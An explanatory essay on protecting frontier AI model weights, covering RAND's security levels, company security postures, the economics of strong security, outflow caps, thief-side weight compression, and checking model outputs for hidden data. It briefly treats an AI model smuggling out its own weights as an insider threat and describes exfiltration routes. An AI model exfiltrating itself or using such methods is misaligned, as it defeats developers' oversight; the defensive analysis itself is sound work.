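# Security research that could make strong protection affordable for many AI developers

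## What has to be protected, and from whom

Frontier AI security protects the most capable AI models of their day from theft, sabotage and misuse. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. A frontier model costs a fortune to make, but it is a set of computer files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Intelligence services are good at copying files, so much of the argument in the field is about whether a private company can protect its models from a capable state, and how much that would cost.

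### Model weights

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude turn text into numbers, combine them with billions of other numbers called weights, and use the result to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. To set the weights, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model while a training program repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. The model's abilities, from grammar to chemistry to finding security flaws in software, come from the final values of its weights.

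Model weights are worth stealing in large part because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one specialised chip running for a year). Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A rival who wants to reproduce such weights needs the chips, the data and the know-how, whereas a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the plan of which calculation follows which), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for a stolen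 copy to produce more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures date from 2024 and have surely changed, but training a frontier model still costs vastly more than using it to answer a question.

A leak is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall the copies. RAND counted at least one leak, and perhaps two, of models that ranked among the best of their day. A language model from Meta leaked in 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked.

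The copy comes without the developer's safeguards, too. Much of what stops a member of the public from planning a cyberattack with a commercial model is machinery around the model. Anthropic (2026), on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for handling catastrophic risks, keeps a plan from October 2024 that has four layers:

- controls on who gets which kind of access
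- classifiers, which are smaller AI programs that screen each question and answer as it passes
- slower monitoring that looks for threats after the fact
- a procedure for finding and closing off "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its rules

All of this runs on computers that Anthropic operates or rents, so none of it is in the files a thief would take. For example, the system card (the technical description that accompanies a release) for Anthropic's 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would have the model without those safeguards.

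Developers train models to refuse certain requests even without an outside filter. This gives limited protection, because anyone who holds the weights can keep training the model until it stops refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) covers this weakness in openly released models, whose weights anyone may download. A stolen model would have much the same weakness, but its developer would never have decided that it was safe to release.

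One reason to concentrate on weights, rather than a company's other secrets, is that the company has the best chance of keeping them secret. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it. Training data comes largely from public sources or commercial sellers. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which makes a copy in transit easier to notice or stop, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full. Researchers and customers need the model's answers, which a company can provide through an interface that never exposes the weights. But a commercial developer cannot just put the machine in a vault, because customers expect answers over the internet at any hour.

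Even if the weights are protected, a competitor can steal algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind a model) or train its own model on the outputs of someone else's, which is called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies attribute distillation to China-based companies.

### RAND's five security levels

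How secure a company is depends on who is attacking it, so RAND's researchers started with the attackers. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at a model's weights. For most attacks, they looked for evidence that someone had already carried out the attack in the real world. They also included attacks that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public proof.

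The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and asked the experts how feasible each attack would be for each class. The scores are rounded averages of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Nobody has measured how feasible the attacks are, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The scale is best read as organised expert judgement, with thresholds that divide a continuum.

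Each class of attacker has a matching security level:

- SL1 withstands amateurs.
- SL2 withstands professional hackers who look for easy openings and put moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3 withstands cybercrime syndicates and most disloyal insiders.
- SL4 withstands most ordinary operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means the intelligence services of major states.
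- SL5 could plausibly withstand the operations to which the most capable of those institutions give top priority.

Note the "plausibly" in SL5. Even on paper, the highest level offers no guarantee.

From here on, "strong security" means SL4 to SL5, because the attackers to defend against change from criminal gangs at SL3 to states at SL4. A gang wants money and will switch to an easier target if a company is hard enough to attack, but a state that wants one particular model has no easier target. It can also recruit employees, intercept deliveries and wait.

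### The attacker at the top of the scale

RAND's scale includes little guidance on how to build an SL5 facility. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started work in March 2025, is trying to provide it. Its first draft is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force plans for an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers can also use state infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades.

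The budget alone is more than ten times what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The access is probably a bigger problem than the money, because the attacker may already have a foothold in a supplier or a network before the operation begins. The routes Thiergart and colleagues list include insiders, network break-ins, physical intrusion, tampering with equipment before delivery, hostile inputs that corrupt an AI system from within, and side-channel attacks, in which a spy recovers secrets from by-products of computation such as power use or radio emissions. A defender has to cover all of these routes because the attacker can choose any of them.

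Thiergart and colleagues think a state will have the strongest incentive to spend heavily on attacking a developer when that developer comes close to automating AI research itself. A model that can do the work of AI researchers is worth more inside the company than in the hands of paying customers, because it speeds up work on the next model. A rival state would want either to have the model or to stop the company from having it. The draft standard therefore covers defence against sabotage of the research and hidden flaws planted in a model through its training data, as well as theft. It also treats an AI model that tries to smuggle out its own weights as a kind of insider threat, though it has no measures specific to that case yet.

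Companies already use models of roughly this sort internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that the company uses heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model. The weights of such a model are still stored on the company's machines, so thieves can target them even if the model is never released.

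AI has made RAND's classes of attackers less distinct. The classes depend on how many skilled people an attacker has and for how long, and AI systems now do part of those people's work. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes the same way of working in every class of attacker its investigators looked at, including lone individuals, with help from attack software that anyone can download. A lone hacker with good software still cannot place a spy in a data centre or pressure a chip supplier, but the spread of these methods suggests that a given level of protection, as RAND defined it in 2024, provides less safety than it used to.

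States benefit from the same tools. On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI-driven tool called Artex to get into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and the FBI. Reuters relayed the story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, but could not confirm it independently. China has historically denied accusations of cyberespionage. If the report is right, it is discouraging for AI companies, because those agencies have classified networks, vetted staff and decades of practice, all of which an AI company would have to acquire quickly.

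### Where the leading companies stand

On the same day, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Jerusalem Post also carried Reuters' summary of this story, and Reuters again could not verify the claim. One critic, Brianna Rosen, spoke to the *Financial Times* on the record. She used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has looked into how both companies protect themselves. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

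Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, replying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, but the rating could be too generous as well as too harsh, because an outsider cannot see a company's mistakes or the defences it keeps quiet about.

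In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic aims its current protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days (several software flaws, used in sequence, that the defender does not yet know about). Anthropic also acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for stopping these attackers.

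Anthropic calls its protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, which is a level on the company's own scale and does not mean RAND's SL3. The difference matters most for insiders. SL3 includes protection against them. Anthropic's original ASL-3 standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but in May 2025, according to the policy's list of changes, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy counts people as sophisticated insiders if they have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, so the term includes some fairly ordinary employees. A company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall a little short of SL3, which is roughly where the *Financial Times* put Anthropic.

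Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder, for three reasons reported by ai.rud.is. New computing capacity keeps arriving from suppliers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. Models improve faster than defences do. And as developers close off easier ways of extracting a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive. Anthropic lists ten controls against theft, including a requirement that two people approve any access to weights. It blacked out the caveats on six of them without indicating which, so readers have no good way to judge how effective the controls are.

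Both companies could presumably do better with existing methods. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that they could, and that the law should require them to. But these methods cost money and could also slow down the company's research. According to Mehta, Rosen's list includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 about six months after deciding to do so, with construction and hardware orders beginning years ahead.

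Some people think strong security is so hard that only a single, very well-funded project could be safe from a determined state. Can research make such security cheap enough for several developers?

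## What it means for research to lower the cost of security

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a December 2024 essay from the research group Forethought, considers whether Western developers should merge into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. A merged project would have more money for security and closer ties to government experts. But Forethought also notes, in a single line, that "R&D breakthroughs" might lower the cost of strong security enough for several projects to have it. Whether that is plausible depends on which costs would fall and what counts as a breakthrough.

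### Four kinds of cost

The one-off cost of a protection is the cost of designing it, writing the software and paying experts to attack it. The design work might include, for instance, finding a way for researchers to use a model all day without direct access to its weights. Once this work is done, a second project can reuse it cheaply. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage proposes that governments and philanthropists pay for public libraries of security software, with worked examples for common models and chips. He acknowledges that each company would still have to write some of its own, because companies' systems differ.

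The per-project cost is what each project must pay for itself, however good the shared designs are. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a project's sites need entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another, shielded enclosures for the machines that process the weights, and encryption devices from two different suppliers on connections between sites. Nobody may be alone in the most sensitive areas, so each project must also pay a second person's salary, even if the blueprints are free.

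Running overhead is the share of computing power or working speed that a project loses while a protection is in use. If encryption slows a training run by 5%, the developer needs about 5% more chips to finish on time. Some protections also restrict how a developer can train. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical cap on how much data can leave a weight zone, the isolated part of a data centre's network where weights are used. Any data above the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks carried between buildings. They acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A speculative workaround is to carry the updates between sites once a day.

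Security measures can also delay and slow research. A developer can make up for overhead by buying more chips, but it cannot recover lost time, and Brundage thinks this matters more than direct spending. If fewer employees may use the weights, fewer can contribute, and if a company divides its research into sealed compartments, fewer people see each problem. A measure that halved research speed would be untenable for a company whose rivals are months behind. Some traditional measures would be even worse. Many of the people American AI companies depend on are not American citizens, so requiring everyone to hold a US security clearance could destroy the lead the rule was meant to protect.

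Anthropic has started to measure how much productivity its own workloads lose under extreme security practices, using prototype environments described in an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). The update gives no figure. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and changed targets, the plan included a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 30 September. Anthropic considers the goal broadly achieved, so it may well have an internal estimate.

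In May, after early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it was planning to put systems for running finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". This is progress on the easier case, since running a finished model involves much less experimentation than building the next one.

Research can help several projects at once in two ways. They can share a result and split its one-off cost, and they can use it to reduce recurring costs, for example by adopting a protection that needs fewer guards or wastes less computing power. Occasionally a protection even saves time. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once to reach many tools and is both safer and more convenient than using a separate password for each.

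### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Three projects each want the same level of security. Designing the protection costs $2 billion, preparing secure sites costs $1 billion per project, and the protection uses 10% of each project's $10 billion computing budget, or another $1 billion. If each project does everything alone, it pays $4 billion, and the three together pay $12 billion.

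Let *n* be the number of projects, *D* the design cost, *S* the site cost, *h* the overhead as a share of computing, and *C* the computing budget of one project. If the projects work separately, they pay a total of *n*(*D* + *S* + *hC*). If they share one design, they pay *D* + *n*(*S* + *hC*), which comes to $8 billion with an overhead of 10%. If research then cuts the overhead to 2%, the total drops to $5.6 billion.

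A single merged project would have the combined computing budget of $30 billion and would need only one design. Its site costs are less clear. Forethought points out that some of an attacker's possible targets, such as separate security systems, increase with the number of projects, while others, such as people and buildings, increase with total size. Costs probably scale similarly, so the table includes one version of the merged project that pays the $1 billion site cost only once and another whose site costs grow in line with its computing.

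| Arrangement (billions of dollars, invented) | Design | Sites | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three projects, three designs, 10% overhead | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Three projects, shared design, 10% overhead | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Three projects, shared design, 2% overhead | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Merged project, one site cost, 10% overhead | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Merged project, one site cost, 2% overhead | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
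| Merged project, sites grow with size, 10% overhead | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Merged project, sites grow with size, 2% overhead | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

If site costs grow with size, merging the three projects saves no more than sharing the design would. If they don't, the merged project costs $2 billion less than the three separate ones. Research that cuts the overhead doesn't change that gap, because it saves the merged project as much as it saves the three separate projects combined.

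Security only has to become cheap enough for each developer to afford, even if protecting three projects still costs more than protecting one. In the example, security initially costs each project 40% as much as its computing. Sharing the design brings that down to about 27%, and cutting the overhead brings it to about 19%. A company might refuse to pay 40% but reluctantly pay 19%.

After both improvements, the sites are the largest cost, at $3 billion of the $5.6 billion total. Another breakthrough in encryption would barely change that total. Further savings would have to come from buildings, equipment and staff, where sharing helps least.

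### Published figures

Nobody appears to have published an itemised price for SL5. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions", but that covers building whole sites, and it is unclear how much of it pays for security. Nevo is one of the researchers who introduced RAND's security-level scale, so he would probably have used a better number if one were available.

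The boldest estimate comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on security at Anthropic. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the write-up of a February 2024 talk, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division. He warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate, and his guess is now almost three years old.

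There is slightly more evidence on the cost of lower security levels. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), since replaced, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related work. In February 2026, after putting ASL-3 into practice, Anthropic wrote that it had been able to do so alone and "at reasonable costs" to the company's operations. Shares of staff and shares of budget aren't directly comparable, but if 5–10% of staff is about right for stopping criminals and a third of the budget is anywhere near right for stopping top-priority state operations, costs rise steeply at the highest security levels.

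Data-centre costs give some idea of which savings would matter most. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. The hypothetical $10 billion computing budget above would pay for a little over a gigawatt. Most of the money goes on computing equipment. If that equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would rise to about $13 billion, and if it lasted seven, it would fall to about $7 billion. Electricity costs about $590 million a year on Epoch's assumptions.

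A protection that wastes 10% of the computing power at such a site therefore wastes about $850 million a year, more than the electricity bill. Thick walls and shielded rooms add to the cost of the building, which is much smaller than the cost of computing. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), likewise finds that computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost, so even large differences in the price of land and labour have little effect on a project's economics. An owner could probably spend a lot more on construction before the extra cost matched that of losing a few percent of the computing power. However, neither model includes the price of vetting staff or inspecting suppliers' parts to a standard that would stop a state.

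Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimate the cost of delay. In their model, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre one year late costs $543 million, or about 5.5% of the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. A three-month delay costs $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity for the life of the site would cost $441 million, less than a one-year delay. Delay is expensive mainly because of lost revenue. At full capacity, a new site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month, and money that arrives later is worth less. Capital also sits idle during the delay, and a developer with less computing power falls behind in training its next models.

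The delays in the Carnegie model come from permits and grid connections, but a site that opens late because its shielding failed an inspection loses money in the same way. In a rough comparison using the same figures, a permanent 10% overhead looks worse for a single data centre than opening a year late. If a protection used up a tenth of the site's output throughout its life while its expenses stayed the same, the site would lose at least a tenth of its value, or about $1 billion, which is nearly twice the cost of the delay.

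This does not refute Brundage's separate concern that researchers will work more slowly every day and that a rival will release the better model. The Carnegie model estimates the cost of a building opening late, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for a research team that has slowed down. That cost may be the largest, but there will be no figure for it until Anthropic or someone else releases measurements.

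### What counts as a breakthrough

Here, a breakthrough is new knowledge that lets a project withstand the same attackers at a lower total cost than any existing method allows. The total includes all four kinds of cost, whoever pays them. A method therefore doesn't qualify if it saves money only by weakening protection or shifting costs to someone else.

Subsidies and legal mandates could also make several projects secure, and people easily confuse them with a research breakthrough, but neither makes security cheaper. If a government pays $1 billion for a project's secure site, the site still costs $1 billion, and securing another project would take another billion. A mandate forces every company to spend the money, which can remove the disadvantage of being the only careful one. Forethought lists the possibility that the US government "might provide or mandate" strong security as a separate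 route from research.

The third is the ordinary adoption of known practice. For example, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a strategy for sites that only run finished models and could protect them from advanced state attackers. These sites would use strict partitions, devices that let data pass in one direction only, and mathematical methods for checking that the system behaves as intended. RAND considers these technologies proven and thinks companies could build such sites today. If so, a company that builds one pays the existing price, with no breakthrough to lower it. The next company to build one may pay less for design, however, because RAND has published part of the thinking.

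The labels matter because each route can fail for different reasons. A subsidy depends on continued funding from the legislature, a mandate depends on inspectors who can tell whether companies comply, and adoption depends on managers who are willing to pay. A breakthrough needs none of these, but it might never happen, and no government can guarantee one by a set date such as 2028.

Some cases are hard to categorize. Nevo wants US agencies to license or release anti-tamper technology, which makes it harder to open a device and extract its secrets. The government has held some of this technology back because it is sensitive. If an agency gave AI companies a chip-sealing technique it had developed for weapons, this would not be a breakthrough under the definition, because nobody would have discovered anything. But it would have the same effect as a breakthrough in the worked example, because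 taxpayers have already paid the one-off cost and three companies could reuse the result as easily as one could.

I would treat such a handover as sharing an old one-off cost. It differs from a breakthrough mostly in how we would predict its timing, which depends on a decision by officials rather than luck in a laboratory. A handover also creates a risk that would not appear in any company's accounts. Foreign intelligence services can more easily obtain and study a technique once it is in thousands of commercial machines, and that technique may still be protecting weapons.

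A government grant for security research is a subsidy, but any cheaper protection it produces is a breakthrough, and the government pays for it only once. Paying the wages of every project's guards would require a permanent subsidy.

A mandate can also lower costs indirectly, through what manufacturers learn. If a law required every developer to buy tamper-resistant chips, manufacturers would get practice in making them and might find cheaper methods. Brundage raises the possibility of such an experience curve, in which a product gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of it, but notes that nobody knows what the curve looks like for weight security.

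### Why companies spend too little

The worked example shows one reason to expect too little research. Cutting the overhead from 10% to 2% saves $800 million for each project and $2.4 billion for all three. A research programme that cost $1.5 billion would therefore save the industry $900 million overall, but a company that paid for it alone and shared the results would lose $700 million and help its competitors. If the company kept the results secret, the other projects would stay expensive to protect, and if it charged for them, the others would pay more than they needed to. A merged project would have a better reason to fund the work because it would receive the whole $2.4 billion saving. Brundage makes the general point that companies may not capture all the benefits of their research, which is one reason governments pay for so much of it.

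Companies also bear only part of the harm when their protection fails. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. Brundage adds that the public may never learn of a theft, in which case the company's reputation would not suffer either. A stolen model that helped someone build a weapon would harm many people who were never the company's customers.

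Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on security will move more slowly than rivals that do not. Ladish calls the result a "tragedy of the commons". Anthropic now argues that some of its own commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Anthropic wrote that the strongest measures might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Companies have an obvious interest in making this argument, since it gives them a reason not to spend the money first, but that does not make it wrong.

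Companies could match one another's security more easily if they could see what their rivals were doing. ailabwatch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, points out that a company cannot simply demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to, so each has reason to suspect the others of cutting corners. Other dangerous industries have faced a similar problem. A RAND review of security rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that the bodies behind the rules had acted because they believed market forces alone were not enough.

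A good reply to all this is that AI companies have strong selfish reasons to protect their models. A company that spends billions on training does not want a competitor to get the resulting model for free. Nevo accepts that these incentives are strong. Forethought thinks that even if the US government set very high security standards and left companies to pay for them, the economic rewards might be large enough to make them comply. There is also some precedent, since Anthropic reached ASL-3 without any law requiring it.

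But companies' self-interest in security weakens towards the top of the scale. A criminal gang that sells a stolen model, or a rival that copies it, takes money from the company directly. A state that quietly steals a model for military research may never take any of the company's customers. Stopping the state costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Ladish expected in 2024 that companies' incentives might lead them to reach SL3, and in some cases SL4, but not SL5. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at or just below SL3, which is consistent with his prediction but also with both companies trying hard and needing more time.

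## Limiting how fast data can leave

Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal, without hiring more guards, by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a typical answer takes up a few kilobytes. With a tight enough limit, answers still get through, but a thief who has taken over those machines needs weeks or months to copy the model. This works whether the thief got in through a zero-day, a bribed employee or a bad password, because if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over its cables, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way.

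The device that enforces an outflow limit can also be simple. It counts the bits on a cable and holds back any above the limit, so it needs far less software than the servers behind it. A developer can put several of these devices from different makers on the same cable, in case one is faulty or compromised.

### From a blog post to a draft standard

Specialists already knew the idea when Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, worked it out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). Greenblatt compared the size of a company's best model with the amount of text it would generate while in use. He assumed that a model is trained on 20 tokens of text for each of its weights. He also assumed that a company would not have its best model generate vastly more text than it was trained on, because training a better model would make more sense by then.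 On these assumptions, the number of tokens a model generates is within a few orders of magnitude of the number of its weights, and possibly close to it.

His example is a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for everyone on Earth, 800 trillion tokens in all. If software could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would be as large as the weights. Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token in a small experiment for the post, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

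Greenblatt, who wrote that he was not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that outflow limits could cheaply force thieves to attack the building itself, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among the more than 100 security controls in its ASL-3 protections. Its systems can block traffic when an unusual amount of data is leaving, and the company expects eventually to set limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish stealing the data before someone noticed. To set limits, Anthropic first had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which also made it better at detecting attacks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed only that the limits make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect, and it gave no figure for them.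 The limits were still on its list of controls in August, according to ai.rud.is.

The physical cap in the SL5 draft standard goes further, because it would hold even if nobody noticed the attack. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a number either, and leave each organisation to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They add that the method only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Otherwise, the developer needs other protections.

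### How long a theft would take

Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights and stores each in one byte, or 8 bits. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Through a cap of 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, it takes 1.6 million seconds to send, or about 18.5 days. In general,

*T* = *W* × *b* / *R*

where *T* is the time in seconds, *W* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bits the thief sends for each weight, and *R* is the cap in bits per second. The developer chooses *R*, but the thief can reduce *b* by compressing the weights before sending them.

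*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Companies already compress weights to run models more cheaply, but their compressed models have to run fast and be usable right away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training, at a small fraction of the original training cost. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was only 1.6% lower than the original's.

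They call this 16-fold compression relative to 16-bit weights, though the exact ratio is nearer 14. The model in the example has 8-bit weights, so they shrink by a factor of only about 7, and the theft takes about 64 hours. If a thief could shrink the 8-bit weights by a full factor of 16, it would take about 28 hours.

There is less evidence on larger models. Brown and colleagues also compressed a model with 7 billion weights to 1.52 bits each and gave it much less repair training. It scored 48.5% on the exam, where guessing would get 25%. That beat the 34% from a leading standard method, but a thief would want a higher score. However, their measurements of compression error suggest that bigger models are easier to compress. Extrapolating from error curves, they project that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, but they did not repair and test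 a model compressed that far.

| Bits sent per weight | Size of the stolen file | Time at 10 megabits a second | Cap that makes the theft last 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no compression) | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 2.1 megabits a second |
| 1.15 (measured on a small model) | 288 gigabytes | 64 hours | 0.30 megabits a second |
| 0.5 (16-fold from one byte) | 125 gigabytes | 28 hours | 0.13 megabits a second |
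| 0.1 (projected) | 25 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 0.03 megabits a second |

A developer has to set the cap seven times lower than the raw size of the weights suggests if they go by the measured result, and 80 times lower if they go by the projection. That range is uncomfortable, particularly because a state could secretly improve on the published methods. The table's figures, however, are for a thief who can use the cable's whole capacity. In practice, a thief would have to share the cable with ordinary traffic or hide in that traffic.

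Delay helps only if someone uses the time to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues model this with a constant chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *d* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*d*. If *p* were 5%, a 64-hour theft would succeed 87% of the time, an 18.5-day theft 39%, and a 90-day theft about 1%. The 5% is invented, and if nobody at a company is watching for theft, *p* is close to zero however low the cap on outgoing data.

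### Making room for the answers

Serving paying customers can require a higher cap. A model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and recording the choice takes about 17 bits, or roughly 2 bytes. A service that writes a million tokens a second therefore needs 16 megabits a second, which exceeds the 10-megabit cap. Greenblatt's post cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or more than a million tokens a second. Traffic has surely grown since. If the developer raised the cap to 16 megabits, a thief with the measured compression and full use of the cable could finish in about 40 hours.

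Developers can compress data too. In Greenblatt's scheme, the developer keeps one copy of a weaker model next to the weights and another outside the protected area, where its theft would do little harm. Both copies predict each token of an answer, so the protected machines need to send only the information the weaker model could not predict. The technique, called arithmetic coding, uses fewer bits for more likely tokens.

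In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations. An ordinary small model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and versions tuned to particular topics reduced it to about 10%. At 10%, serving a million tokens a second takes only 1.6 megabits a second of bandwidth. If outgoing data is capped at that rate, a thief who compresses the 2-terabyte model sevenfold needs about 17 days to steal it, so the developer's tenfold compression of answers roughly offsets the thief's compression of the weights.

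The two copies of the weaker model must make exactly the same predictions for the compressed text to be decodable, but small rounding differences between chips can make the predictions differ.

To compress further, the developer has to change the text. When Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible, the results compressed to 3–4% of the original size. They also tried a version of Twenty Questions, in which a small model outside sends a strong model ten yes-or-no questions about a problem and only the answers leave. Among problems that the small model had failed but the strong one could solve, the small model then solved 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones.

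These figures overstate how well the method works. On most of the tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions (for example, 19% against 23% on school mathematics), and the strong model was given the correct solution before it replied. Tenfold compression of ordinary text is a much safer basis for planning.

The cap is least disruptive when a model works mainly for its own developer. Researchers can work at a site next to the weights, and text that AI agents write for one another never needs to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer goes out, sending summaries in place of raw results, and having the protected model write plans for experiments that weaker models carry out elsewhere. Reading speed also limits how much data employees need. If 5,000 of them each read five tokens a second around the clock,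 they would need 0.4 megabits a second. Tenfold compression would reduce that to 0.04, well below the 0.30-megabit cap in the table.

The cap is expensive for a mass-market service because pictures, speech and video take far more data than text. Cheap models are also a problem. Companies deliberately make them small and use them to generate enormous amounts of output, so the model file is smaller and the traffic is larger. Greenblatt expected his scheme to work less well for these models.

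Training across several sites is the worst case for limiting outgoing data, because the sites have to exchange updates. A full set of updates has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. Sending one set a day at one byte per number would take about 185 megabits a second, and a thief could use the same connection to copy the uncompressed weights in a day. Thiergart and colleagues therefore confine each weight zone to one facility.

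### Checking the answers for hidden data

Where the cap has to be loose, the developer can try to keep thieves from sending stolen data within it. A thief who controls the servers can hide data in ordinary-looking answers by influencing the choice between plausible words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and a random-number generator then picks one. Its picks depend on a starting number called a seed. If the developer fixes the seed, a separate, trusted server can process the same question and work out which tokens an uncompromised server would have sent.

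The trusted server can be slow, so the developer can build it from simpler and more isolated hardware and software. It also does less work than the main server, because it reads a finished answer in one go, which typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens a second as writing one. Checking every answer would therefore take, very roughly, between a tenth and a third of the computing used to write it. This overhead is noticeable, but the same check also finds ordinary bugs. The main server could instead prove cryptographically that it ran the model correctly, but this is far too slow for now. For models the size of Meta's old LLaMA-2, a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

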